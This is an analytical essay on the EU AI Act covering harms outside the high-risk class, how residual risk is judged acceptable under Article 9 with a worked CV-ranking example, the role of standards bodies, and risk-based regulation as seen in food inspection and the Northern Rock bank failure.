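Harms that build up across minimal-risk systems are even harder to detect. According to its answers to common questions, the European Commission estimated while preparing its proposal that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate is old, and it covers only the number of systems, not how many people use them or how much harm they do.

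Annex III does not cover tools that help applicants tailor their CVs. One such tool is harmless, but if most applicants use them, recruiters may come to expect polished CVs, and people who write their own may lose interviews. No single provider would be responsible, and the Act does not require anyone to measure the effect.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes the related objection that the Act treats systemic risk from general-purpose models mainly as a technical property of the model, and overlooks the settings in which people use it and the institutions that oversee it. Khutsishvili draws on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that bureaucracies need clear categories to function. This may also help explain the gap around CV tools, since a product with a named maker is much easier to categorise than a change in the labour market.

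In 2021, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguished societal harm from harm to individuals and harm to groups. Societal harm damages an interest everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. A rejected applicant can sue, and an association can collect cases from many members of a group, but societal harm may leave no particular victim to bring a complaint. Smuha drew on environmental law to propose that members of the public be able to obtain information and challenge decisions without proving that they had been harmed themselves.

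The AI Act partly accounts for harm to groups and to democracy. Its impact assessments must name the groups a system is likely to affect, and its first article lists democracy and the rule of law among the things it protects. But its definition of a serious incident doesn't list damage to an election, which counts only if it also breaches fundamental rights law or causes another listed harm. The reporting duty for AI systems also covers only high-risk ones, so a general chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date would usually fall outside it.

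The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers some of this by requiring very large online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections and public debate. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office supervises AI built into these services and starts from their DSA assessments. A DSA assessment can bring into view a recommendation algorithm that spreads lies to millions of people, even if the algorithm is minimal-risk under the AI Act. The same algorithm in an app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU does not need a DSA assessment.

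### Electricity and data workers

Article 1 of the AI Act also mentions environmental protection, and serious harm to the environment counts as a serious incident. But most of AI's environmental impact comes from the electricity and water that data centres routinely use. The technical file for a high-risk system must include the computing resources used to develop it, but not the energy it consumes in use. Makers of general-purpose models generally have to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and authorities can ask to see this. These records are not enough to calculate how much electricity recruitment software, for example, uses across Europe.

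The classes also leave out the people who prepare training data. The provider of a high-risk system has to describe how it labelled its data, but not what the labellers earned. In 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer.

Both omissions are harder to defend in the AI Act than in the rules on lifts, where a safety certificate doesn't record the steelworkers' wages or the steelworks' emissions because those are matters for other laws. The AI Act, unlike the rules on lifts, names environmental protection among its aims. Labellers' working conditions also affect the product, because exhausted people make mistakes, and a program that learns from wrong labels may give applicants wrong scores.

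### AI that helps to write laws

Suppose a ministry uses a language model to summarise 20,000 responses to a consultation on rents, and the summary leaves out an objection from 300 disabled tenants. The resulting law could affect every tenant in the country, although the software made no decision about any of them. Annex III lists AI that assists judges and AI intended to influence elections, but not AI that helps officials prepare legislation.

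The legal scholars Rangone and Megale argue that the use of AI in law and rule-making hides risks that the AI Act does not cover. They attribute this to sorting risks in advance, which can misclassify an application. They add that the Act is not flexible enough to correct such errors easily.

The duty to disclose AI-written text doesn't help much, because most ministries could use the exception for text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. The reviewer might still miss the tenants' objection.

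Rangone and Megale think a new AI Act is unrealistic and look instead to codes of conduct and national rules on how public authorities use AI. National rules seem more promising, because officials under time pressure could ignore a voluntary code. A parliament could, for example, require every bill to state which AI tools its drafters used and what they used them for.

### What other laws record

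Other laws may require records or disclosure about a system that is outside the high-risk class. Annex III does not include software that selects tenants, but under the GDPR a large housing company has to keep records of how it processes personal data, and a rejected applicant can ask to see the data it holds about them. EU equality law also forbids racial discrimination in access to housing. The AI Act leaves these laws in force, along with consumer protection and product safety law. It also allows member states to give workers stronger protection than it does. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff.

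Some firms examine their systems even when the law does not require it. An expert who carries out assessments told FRA that many clients ask for a lighter rights check on systems outside the high-risk class, because these systems can also discriminate.

However, a right to ask is of little use to a tenant who does not know that software was involved. The high-risk class also makes other laws easier to enforce, because Article 77 gives equality bodies and similar authorities access to the documents that the AI Act requires. Under the Omnibus, they request these documents through the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products, but keep any power they have under other laws to ask a firm directly. An equality body that suspects a CV-ranking program of bias can obtain its technical file, but a tenant-selection program may not have one, because nobody had to write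 it. Leaving a use out of the high-risk class therefore also makes it harder to examine under equality law.

### The burden of being recorded

More visibility is not always better for the people concerned. To find out whether a ranking program disadvantages Muslims, a firm needs to know which applicants are Muslim, and many applicants would rather not say. One company described this to FRA as a "paradox", because it needs sensitive data to prove that it does not discriminate. Another used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity, which CVs often omit, but a test based on nationality would count a French citizen of Algerian descent as French.

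The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to check for bias, if strictly necessary. The European Union has now extended this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough, limit who has access, not share the data with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias, so whether discrimination by a minimal-risk system is discovered will depend partly on whether its provider chooses to check.

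Records can burden employees as well. When police use AI to identify people from biometric data at a distance, the system's logs must record which officers checked each match. This helps an investigator after a wrongful arrest, but it could also let a police chief count how often each officer rejected the system's matches. Officers who know this may reject fewer matches, even when the matches are wrong.

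## Acceptable risk: who decides how much is enough

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, someone must judge that its remaining risks are small enough. For most uses in Annex III, the provider makes this judgment itself, and Article 9 of the AI Act sets out how it should do so.

### From a list of dangers to a verdict

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the product's life and keep repeating four steps. For the firm with the CV-ranking program, they might look like this:

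1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the program as intended. Bias against older applicants is one.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who never reads past the first five names.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from customers already using the program.
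4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures.

The firm must first reduce risks through the program's design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks that remain, such as a warning when a score rests on very little information. It also gives customers instructions and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it tests the program against metrics and thresholds that it chooses itself but must fix in advance, so it can't adjust them after seeing the results.

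Article 9(5) requires that the remaining, or residual, risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges or by what standard.

The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. On a literal reading, a risk that none of these could reasonably reduce is not counted, so it cannot make the total risk unacceptable. It is also unclear whether providers must take measures against misuse. Step 4 refers only to the risks from step 1, which concern intended use, but the rule on design covers every risk the provider has identified and evaluated. An authority would probably expect measures against misuse, since estimating its risks would otherwise serve little purpose.

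### What the drafts said

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the versions that the EU institutions took into their final negotiations. Setting two of those versions beside the law shows which ideas survived:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far design must reduce risk | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
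| The verdict on what remains | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |

The Commission's draft also required providers to inform users of the residual risks. Article 9 no longer includes that sentence, although providers must still give deployers the information listed in Article 13.

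Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "as far as possible" was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and the standards body then clarified that European law left no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices reported that nobody knew when to stop adding precautions. One piece of advice to manufacturers was to put the economic analysis in a separate document, so the strict rule had apparently led firms to hide their reasoning.

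They preferred a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. A court considers how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

One proposed compromise is the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a firm may forgo a precaution only when the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In some versions, the disproportion must be larger for greater risks. Engineers often combine ALARP with three bands of risk. They rule out intolerable risks, leave negligible ones alone, and tolerate those in between only once they are as low as reasonably practicable.

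### One gap, three tests

The choice between these tests can change what a firm has to do. Suppose the CV-ranking program gives an unduly low score to 8 per cent of suitable applicants under 50 and to 12 per cent of suitable applicants over 50. If 5,000 suitable people over 50 apply through it each year, the gap of four percentage points costs about 200 of them a fair chance. The firm could take two measures, one after the other, without affecting younger applicants:

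| Measure | Yearly cost | Error rate for over-50s | Errors avoided | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the program | €50,000 | Falls from 12% to 10% | 100 | €500 |
| Add many more CVs from older people to the training data | €350,000 | Falls from 10% to 9% | 50 | €7,000 |

Suppose also that the firm values each avoided error at €2,000. If it simply compares costs and benefits, it should retrain the program and stop there, which leaves a gap of two points. Under ALARP, it can skip the second measure only if a cost of 3.5 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. "As far as technically feasible", taken literally, requires both measures and leaves a gap of one point.

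The result depends heavily on the figure of €2,000 per error, and no test of the program can show whether that figure is right. At €8,000, even the plain comparison would require both measures, and at €400 it would require neither.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the final Act lets firms count costs at all. The Act aims to support innovation, and "appropriate" measures could mean proportionate ones, but Article 9, unlike the law on medical devices, does not mention benefits. Costs probably count to some extent, because the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce. But firms would then weigh costs when deciding which risks to consider, and outsiders are less likely to notice this at that stage.

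Equality law sets a separate limit. If the remaining gap amounts to unlawful age discrimination, calling it acceptable in a risk file does not make it lawful. EU equality law does not set a percentage either, and whether an employer can justify a disadvantage depends on the circumstances.

### Acceptable and trustworthy

Applicants may tolerate a risk only because they don't know about it or need the job. A risk can be reasonable, in that further precautions would cost too much, and still be more than society should allow. Calling a risk acceptable means judging that a firm may expose people to it. Whether people should trust the firm and its program is a separate question.

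Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission's proposal promised trustworthy AI but in practice treated a system as trustworthy once experts had judged its risks acceptable. They reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector and found no simple link between what experts approve and what citizens trust. In one American experiment, participants recognised that algorithmic judges might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted them less than human judges and were less willing to take a case to a court that used them. None of the empirical papers had studied EU citizens.

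People can also trust a system too much. Several studies found that people trust a system more when a human takes part in the decision. A firm could therefore win trust without making older applicants any better off, by adding a reviewer who almost never changes a score.

Laux and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be earned over time through repeated checks and accountability, and that a label applied before sale cannot establish it. Article 9 of the Act partly meets this objection by requiring regular reviews and the use of data from customers. But the provider still decides once, before anyone has used the product, whether it passes, and if so attaches the CE marking, which shows conformity with EU law. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes this marking as a heuristic, a shortcut for people who can't examine the system themselves. A recruiter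 who sees it learns that the provider has declared the system's residual risk acceptable, but not how large that risk is.

### Who writes the method

The legislators required residual risk to be acceptable and left the detailed method to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The provider applies the method and, for hiring software, carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, particularly where no harmonised standard is available.

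So far the provider has little method to apply. Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was finished by October 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June and published it in July, and it gained legal effect in October.

EN 18286 concerns only the duties in Article 17, so its legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) implies by saying that the standard "changes everything". As the European Commission explains in its revised request to CEN and CENELEC, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only for the requirements it covers. A firm that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a procedure for managing risk, but not that a gap of two points is acceptable.

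The standard on risk management may not settle how much risk is acceptable either. The Commission asked for standards that suit every high-risk system, and no single threshold would fit both CV software and border control. The standard will more likely require the firm to choose a threshold, justify it and write it down.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting process and that the public cannot find out whom the experts involved represent. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and officials replied that they held no documents showing them.

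In its answer to the Ombudsman, the European Commission called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity". Seven of its officials observe the AI committee and advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission can still refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, and the Parliament or a member state can formally object to one after it has been cited. These powers are useful against a standard that contradicts the Act, but less useful where the Act's only criterion is "acceptable" risk, because many different standards would be compatible with that.

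The committee is open to some groups outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But participation takes time and money, and a software company can more easily send someone to three years of meetings than a group for older jobseekers can.

### Government at a distance

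Rose and Miller use the phrase "government at a distance" for rule that works through the calculations of people who are formally independent of the state. Article 17, for example, requires the firm to write down how it controls design changes, manages data, tests its product and reports incidents, and which managers and staff are responsible for what.

Under such a system, a programmer who wants to change the scoring formula records the change, reruns the tests for bias and waits for the person responsible for compliance to approve the results. No official knows about the formula, but the firm now monitors itself and produces the evidence that an authority would use against it if something went wrong.

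Car factories had quality systems long before the AI Act, and those systems can be explained without Foucault. An ordinary quality system mainly serves the customer, who will complain if the product is bad. The firm's customers are employers, who may never notice that the program underrates older applicants, and some may not mind. Article 17 requires the firm to watch for harm to people who pay it nothing, which it would otherwise have less reason to do.

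If this reading is right, self-observation will change decisions inside firms. It would be wrong, at least for hiring software, if most providers bought a ready-made risk file from a consultant and the person named in it never delayed a release. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of risk reports with the dates of design changes, since reports that always come after the product is finished are probably just paperwork.

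### Smuha and Yeung's objection

In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung object that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Yeung sat on the 52-member expert group that advised the Commission from 2018, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019. The group recommended a risk-based approach, but it also asked for precaution against threats of substantial harm and suggested that the Commission consider making stakeholder consultation mandatory. Smuha and Yeung say the Commission ignored the advice on precaution altogether in its 2020 White Paper.

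In their view, the mistake was to borrow the EU's system for product safety, which treats AI as an object, like a toy or a bag of fertiliser, that its maker can test and certify before sale. But the harm a hiring program does depends partly on the employers, recruiters and labour market around it.

The hiring example supports their main point. The firm decides whether a two-point gap is acceptable, and it saves €350,000 a year if it accepts the gap. The 50 older applicants who lose out have no say and will probably never learn of the decision. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that in 2000 the Commission itself called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility".

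The criticism about redress applies somewhat less to the final Act than to the proposal. People can now complain to a market surveillance authority and, for many high-risk uses, ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision. Neither right lets an applicant challenge the threshold in the provider's risk file.

Defenders of the Act answer that only the firm can find out what retraining would cost and how many errors it would prevent, and that an official who guessed at these figures would set bad rules. That is a reason for the firm to supply the numbers in the table, but it doesn't justify letting the firm decide what a lost chance is worth or how much inequality to leave in place.

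Another defence is that detailed public rules age quickly. A 2021 law that prescribed tests for the CV software of the time might have fitted language models badly. This is a good argument against writing techniques into law, but a limit on the gap between age groups would apply whatever technique the program used. The standards have also progressed slowly, which makes it hard to argue that private bodies are quicker. They may still be quicker than a parliament, since Annex III covers many different uses and each might need several limits.

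Fraser and Bello y Villarino see a further danger in leaving the matter to industry. Where standards are vague, firms will look to current practice at the largest companies, and that can change for commercial reasons. In January 2023, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, under competition from OpenAI. (Makers of the most capable general-purpose models also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, under separate rules.)

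### Could the threshold be public?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the political decision from the technical one. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, $\delta$, and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Statistical tests then put an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the developer gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than $\delta$.

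Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They also compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, because a society that sets one accepts a certain number of accidents in exchange for mobility.

The tests treat the system as a black box. They make small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a camera image, and record the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tests can estimate how often such changes would cause an error. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for chance. On small networks for which an exact answer was available, the estimates were within one percentage point of it.

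The margin for chance is a serious obstacle to copying aviation. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of samples has to be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

even if the tests find no failures, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, a limit of one failure in 100 takes about 23,000 samples. A limit of one in a billion takes more than two billion billion. Other statistical methods need far fewer, but still billions. The approach therefore suits ordinary errors much better than very rare ones.

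It also would not catch the hiring program's bias. The tests measure whether small changes to a CV alter the result, and a program that underrates older applicants every time gives stable results. Levy and Perl say that their certificate does not address fairness.

Their division of labour could still work with a different test. An authority could allow a gap of at most three points and require firms to show with 95 per cent confidence that they met this limit. After retraining, the firm's measured gap is two points. If it tested 1,000 suitable applicants from each age group, the true gap could be as high as 4.1 points, so the program would fail. With 10,000 from each group, the upper bound would fall to 2.7 points and the program would pass. A small firm may not have that many CVs, which is a reason for authorities to offer shared test data.

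The authority would also have to decide who counts as suitable. If the test relies on the opinions of past recruiters who underrated older people, many suitable older applicants will be missing from the figures and the gap will look smaller than it is. A firm could also meet a limit on the gap by making more errors about younger applicants rather than fewer about older ones, so the authority would need to limit the errors themselves as well.

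A public threshold can also be lax. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring, under which a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The rule compares all applicants, not just suitable ones, but the CV program would pass the same test on suitable applicants even before retraining. It gives a fair score to 88 per cent of suitable older applicants and 92 per cent of suitable younger ones, a ratio of about 96 per cent. The firm would then have official support for doing nothing about the 200 people a year who lose a fair chance.

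The number would still partly answer Smuha and Yeung's objection, because an association of older workers could read it and campaign to change it. Article 9 would also be needed, because an authority can set limits only for harms it knows how to measure, and the firm would still have to look for the others.

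## Institutional risk: how regulators set priorities and protect themselves

A limit on errors in hiring software does little for older applicants if nobody checks whether firms comply. No authority can check every product, so inspectors have to choose, even among products in the same risk class. For example, a program that scores CVs and a program that marks exams are both high-risk, but inspectors may have time to check only one.

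### The case for ranking

Suppose an authority supervises 1,000 firms and can inspect 100 of them a year. Each of 100 high-risk firms has a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault, and each of the other 900 has a 1 per cent chance. If inspectors choose firms at random, they will visit about ten high-risk firms and 90 lower-risk ones, and can expect to find about four faults. If they visit only the high-risk firms, they can expect to find 30, and the lower-risk firms lose no time to unnecessary inspections.

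Uniform inspection therefore wastes effort on both sides. The Hampton Review, a 2005 British government report, recommended ranking by risk for this reason, and the government later made it a legal duty for almost all the country's regulators.

The other argument for risk-based regulation is openness. An authority with too few inspectors always has priorities, but if they are unwritten, they may depend on an inspector's habits or on which company has friends in the ministry. The literature review *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (Van der Heijden, 2019) adopts Black and Baldwin's definition, which requires a "transparent, systematic, and defensible framework". If the ranking is public, a trade union can ask why hiring software comes below credit scoring, and the authority has to give a reason.

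A written ranking can also protect inspectors from politicians. Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues (2022), in *Why regulators assess risk differently*, found that English food inspectors had developed their own scoring system in the 1990s, before any law required one. It helped them ration their time and respond to businesses that complained and to local politicians who wanted growth more than strict enforcement.

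This is a strong case, and most critics of risk-based regulation accept that somebody has to set priorities. But the calculation starts from a fixed total of 100 inspections. The order of visits would be the same if the government cut the total to 50, so the calculation can't show that an authority has enough staff.

### Danger to the public and danger to the regulator

*A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, which threaten the public, from institutional risks, which threaten the organisations that manage them. If an authority overlooks a hiring program that underrates older applicants, those applicants lose jobs. The authority suffers only if somebody finds out, in which case it may lose its reputation, its budget or its director.

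Risks to the public and risks to the regulator often coincide, but not always. A chatbot that insults a minister on television harms hardly anyone, yet the regulator will have to explain itself the same day. If hiring systems unfairly reject thousands of applicants across many employers, the regulator may never face criticism for it.

Rothstein and colleagues explain how concern with institutional risk can grow. No regulator can prevent every harm, and demands for openness and accountability make its failures easier to see. A regulator can defend itself by describing its work in terms of risk, because if it has only promised to make harm less likely, it can present some failures as expected. It then starts using the same tools to manage threats to itself. Eventually, risk defines what the regulator works on, how it works and why it exists, which is what Rothstein and colleagues mean by colonisation.

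On this account, officials talk more about risk because the demands on them have changed, whereas Beck thought the dangers themselves had changed. The theory also bears on the AI Act's public database of high-risk systems. A full database would help applicants, but it would also show which systems the authority had never examined. Officials might therefore have a reason to prefer a less complete one, although nothing suggests that this was why the Omnibus shortened some entries.

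The theory is easy to overuse. Nearly everything a regulator does to protect the public also protects the regulator, so an inspection that prevents a scandal is no evidence of colonisation. Only cases where the two aims require different actions can test the theory.

### Setting the limits of blame in advance

*The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management* (Black, 2005) discusses ARROW, the framework that Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was then using to assess banks and insurers, and connects risk-based management with the "parameters of blame". A regulator that states which failures it will try hardest to prevent also implies which ones it should not be blamed for. In 2003 the FSA published a paper on regulation in what it called a "non-zero failure world". Fry notes that Australia's financial supervisor also makes clear that some failures are inevitable.

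Such statements are true as well as convenient. A supervisor that prevented every bank failure would have to forbid most lending, and the public is better off knowing this before a bank collapses than after. But the regulator itself decides which failures are tolerable, and it has an interest in that decision.

Prosecutors can also use a written rating against the inspectors who gave it, for example if a firm rated as safe later poisons its customers. French food inspectors told Borraz and colleagues that they rarely award the top grade for compliance because they nearly always find something wrong. They may simply be thorough, but inspectors who feared blame would behave the same way.

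### The firms nobody visits

In the example above, inspectors who visit only the risky firms miss about nine serious faults at the other 900. Suppose those 900 firms notice that nobody inspects them, and their fault rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The firms ranked as safe would then have 45 faults, more than the risky ones, but the ranking would not change because it depends on inspections that no longer take place.

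In van der Heijden's summary, Black and Baldwin warn that regulators tend to focus on rare disasters at the expense of frequent, minor harms, which can accumulate until they cause serious damage and political conflict.

A partial remedy is to set aside some visits for firms chosen at random. If inspectors spend 20 of their 100 visits on the 900 low-ranked firms, they miss about six faults that they would have found at risky ones. But if the fault rate among the low-ranked firms has reached 5 per cent, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one fault and learning that something has changed. An authority that counts only the faults it finds will not think the random visits worthwhile.

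Black and Baldwin also propose distinguishing the danger inherent in an activity from how well the firm manages it, a firm's willingness to comply from its ability to do so, and stable risks from those likely to grow. A start-up that wants to test its CV program for bias but doesn't know how needs advice, while a large company that knows how but doesn't bother probably needs a fine. The AI Act puts both companies' programs in the same class, so an authority would have to make this distinction itself.

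### Kaminski on what risk regulation assumes

Some distortions come from the legal form and would remain even if officials had no fear of blame. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that lawmakers who choose risk regulation take on assumptions from the fields where it developed. They tend to assume that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it. Like Orwat and colleagues, Kaminski warns that risk regulation works best on measurable harms and can make political choices look technical. It usually does not compensate people who have been hurt.

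The AI Act's bans are an exception to the assumption that every technology will be used, though they cover only nine practices. The point about compensation fits the Act better. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. The new product liability directive covers software that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job interview. A rejected applicant has to sue the employer under equality law for that.

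Kaminski adds that AI risk regulation often lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. Inspectors learn from every successful claim where a product has caused harm. When there are few claims, an authority depends more on a ranking drawn up in advance to set its priorities.

### Four countries rank the same factory

Since 2004, EU law has required food inspections to be done "on a risk basis". Inspectors must consider the hazard in the food or process, the firm's record, the reliability of its own checks, and any other sign that it is breaking the rules. The law does not set the weight of each factor.

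Borraz and colleagues compared how England, Germany, France and the Netherlands carried out this instruction. They interviewed 50 officials, inspectors and people in the food business, surveyed the German states, and read 26 reports by EU auditors. In one of their examples, the French inspectors' formula ranks a large factory with a perfect record as riskier than a small factory with the worst possible record. Both make equally hazardous food, but the large factory sells to sensitive consumers, such as babies, while the small one sells to ordinary adults.

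The figures for England and Germany below come from applying those countries' published scales to the same two factories, assuming that neither factory has a particular risk of botulism.

| Country | How the score works | Large factory, perfect record | Small factory, worst record |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Multiplies hazard, volume, consumers' sensitivity and record | 320 | 160 |
| England | Adds points, about two-thirds of them for hazard | 97 | 115 |
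| Germany | Adds points, 60 per cent of them for hazard | At most 120 | At least 180 |
| Netherlands, from 2007 | Counts recent offences and ignores hazard | Green | Red |

All four countries applied the same law in a single market, and the EU's auditors raised hardly any objections to the scoring methods themselves.

Borraz and colleagues trace the differences mainly to each country's legal traditions and how well its food industry is organised. In France, the constitutional principle of equality makes inspectors wary of judging a manager's character. German companies can challenge an inspection in court as arbitrary, and a long checklist makes such a challenge harder. Dutch trade associations were strong enough to run their own certification schemes, so the state relied on them.

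Self-protection also played a part. A representative of the French inspectors' union said that the score "provided some comfort, including judicially". The threats to regulators included courts in Germany, blame for food scandals in France and local politicians in England. This is decent evidence that institutional risk affects how regulators rank firms, but it does not show that the rankings are wrong. Borraz and colleagues did not compare rates of food poisoning, so their study cannot show which country's inspectors chose best.

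Inspectors in all four countries admitted that the 2004 law had not fundamentally changed how they set priorities. They had turned their existing habits into formulas. This finding is awkward for the governmentality reading. If a technique of rule that the EU prescribed left inspectors' conduct largely unchanged, the AI Act's classes may also change less than their design suggests.

The Dutch food authority did too few inspections to keep its risk ratings up to date. It promised fewer visits to firms that joined private certification schemes, and staff cuts reduced its inspections by about 25 per cent between 2010 and 2017. Around 90 per cent of food manufacturers joined a scheme, but fewer than 3 per cent of restaurants and caterers did. Small firms saw no reason to pay for certification when an inspector might not come for years. By 2020 more than half of all food businesses had no rating,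 because nobody had inspected them recently enough. The authority stopped using the ratings as its main guide and began to analyse whole food chains instead. Inspectors were left to choose individual firms by what one of them called "gut feeling".

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that had grown by about 20 per cent a year for a decade. It did not have enough savers to pay for its lending, so it sold packages of mortgages to investors and borrowed for short periods in the financial markets. At the start of Bruni and Llewellyn's essay collection *The Failure of Northern Rock* (2009), Llewellyn explains the danger in this model. These markets were unlikely to all close at once, but if they did, the bank could not continue. They closed in the summer of 2007. In September, after news came out that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for help, customers withdrew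 about £3 billion in three days. The government guaranteed the deposits and later nationalised the bank.

The FSA had rated Northern Rock "high impact", meaning that its failure would do serious damage. Yet only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked on the bank permanently, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, although other teams also visited it. In February 2006 the supervisors proposed a full review every two years, but Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008), an analysis of the FSA's internal audit, reports that managers chose to hold one every three years.

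The auditors examined the period from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that they counted eight supervisory meetings with Northern Rock, of which five took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. The average for the five largest retail banks was 43. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a programme for reducing its risks. Until June 2006 it belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers, and it came under three successive department heads.

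Some of these were faults in applying the method, which better staff following the same rules would have avoided. Supervisors broke standard practice by failing to keep records of key meetings, and they did not enter the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database. They also did not understand that they were supposed to keep reassessing the bank between full reviews.

Other faults would have remained even if everyone had followed the rules. The FSA did not require supervisors to give its risk panels developed financial analysis, so a panel could approve a rating without seeing how unusual the bank's funding was. Reviews were also too far apart for a bank growing that fast. On a three-year cycle, the next full review was due in February 2009, 17 months after the run. The two-year cycle that supervisors wanted would have put it in February 2008, still too late. The yearly reviews that the auditors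 later recommended would have put one in February 2007, before the run.

Staffing belongs partly to both groups. The department for large banks lost 20 people in four years while its workload grew. Pollock quotes the auditors' concern that basic work, including work on whether banks could keep funding themselves, had been "squeezed out as a result of prioritisation decisions". The FSA ranked its tasks, as risk-based regulation recommends, but it ranked the work on bank funding too low. It also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis.

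The FSA ranked Northern Rock near the top for impact but regarded its failure as improbable. The markets had always lent to the bank before, so there was little warning in its history. Because the FSA combined impact with probability, it treated a dangerous bank as one that needed little attention.

The FSA presented the case as a failure of execution in a press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Its board confirmed its support for the underlying philosophy of regulation and repeated that the primary responsibility lay with banks' directors. Black's account of blame predicts this response, since the response leaves the framework intact. The FSA's position was also partly correct. In the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* of January 2008, MPs called the bank's directors the "principal authors" of its difficulties.

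But the FSA's defence did not fit its remedy very well. The finance professor Varma objected in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* that a major overhaul of supervision made no sense if Northern Rock was an outlier. The FSA planned to hire 100 more bank supervisors, which suggests that it thought the weakness extended beyond one team.

The FSA said it was by no means certain that better supervision would have saved the bank, and Llewellyn writes that nobody had predicted such a sudden collapse in lending. Supervisors could still have pressed the bank to borrow for longer periods or hold more cash. The audit is good evidence that the FSA focused on the wrong risks, but weaker evidence of what better supervision would have achieved. The framework also did not shield the FSA from blame. The committee's chairman said that the FSA had in effect admitted a "dereliction of duty".

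### Powers and staff under the AI Act

National authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's technical file and test data from its provider, and its source code if other methods of checking have failed. They will also be able to order a firm to correct or withdraw a product. The maximum fine for breaching most of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

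Authorities need staff to use these powers. The Act requires them to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects, but it sets no minimum number. In 2025, the Commission reported that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including people who work on policy and on promoting AI. The Omnibus has since given the office more systems to supervise.

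The FSA had more than 2,000 staff and assigned three to the bank that failed, which suggests that total staff numbers can mislead. For the AI Act, it will be more useful to know how many people in each country can read a technical file for hiring software, and how many other duties they have.

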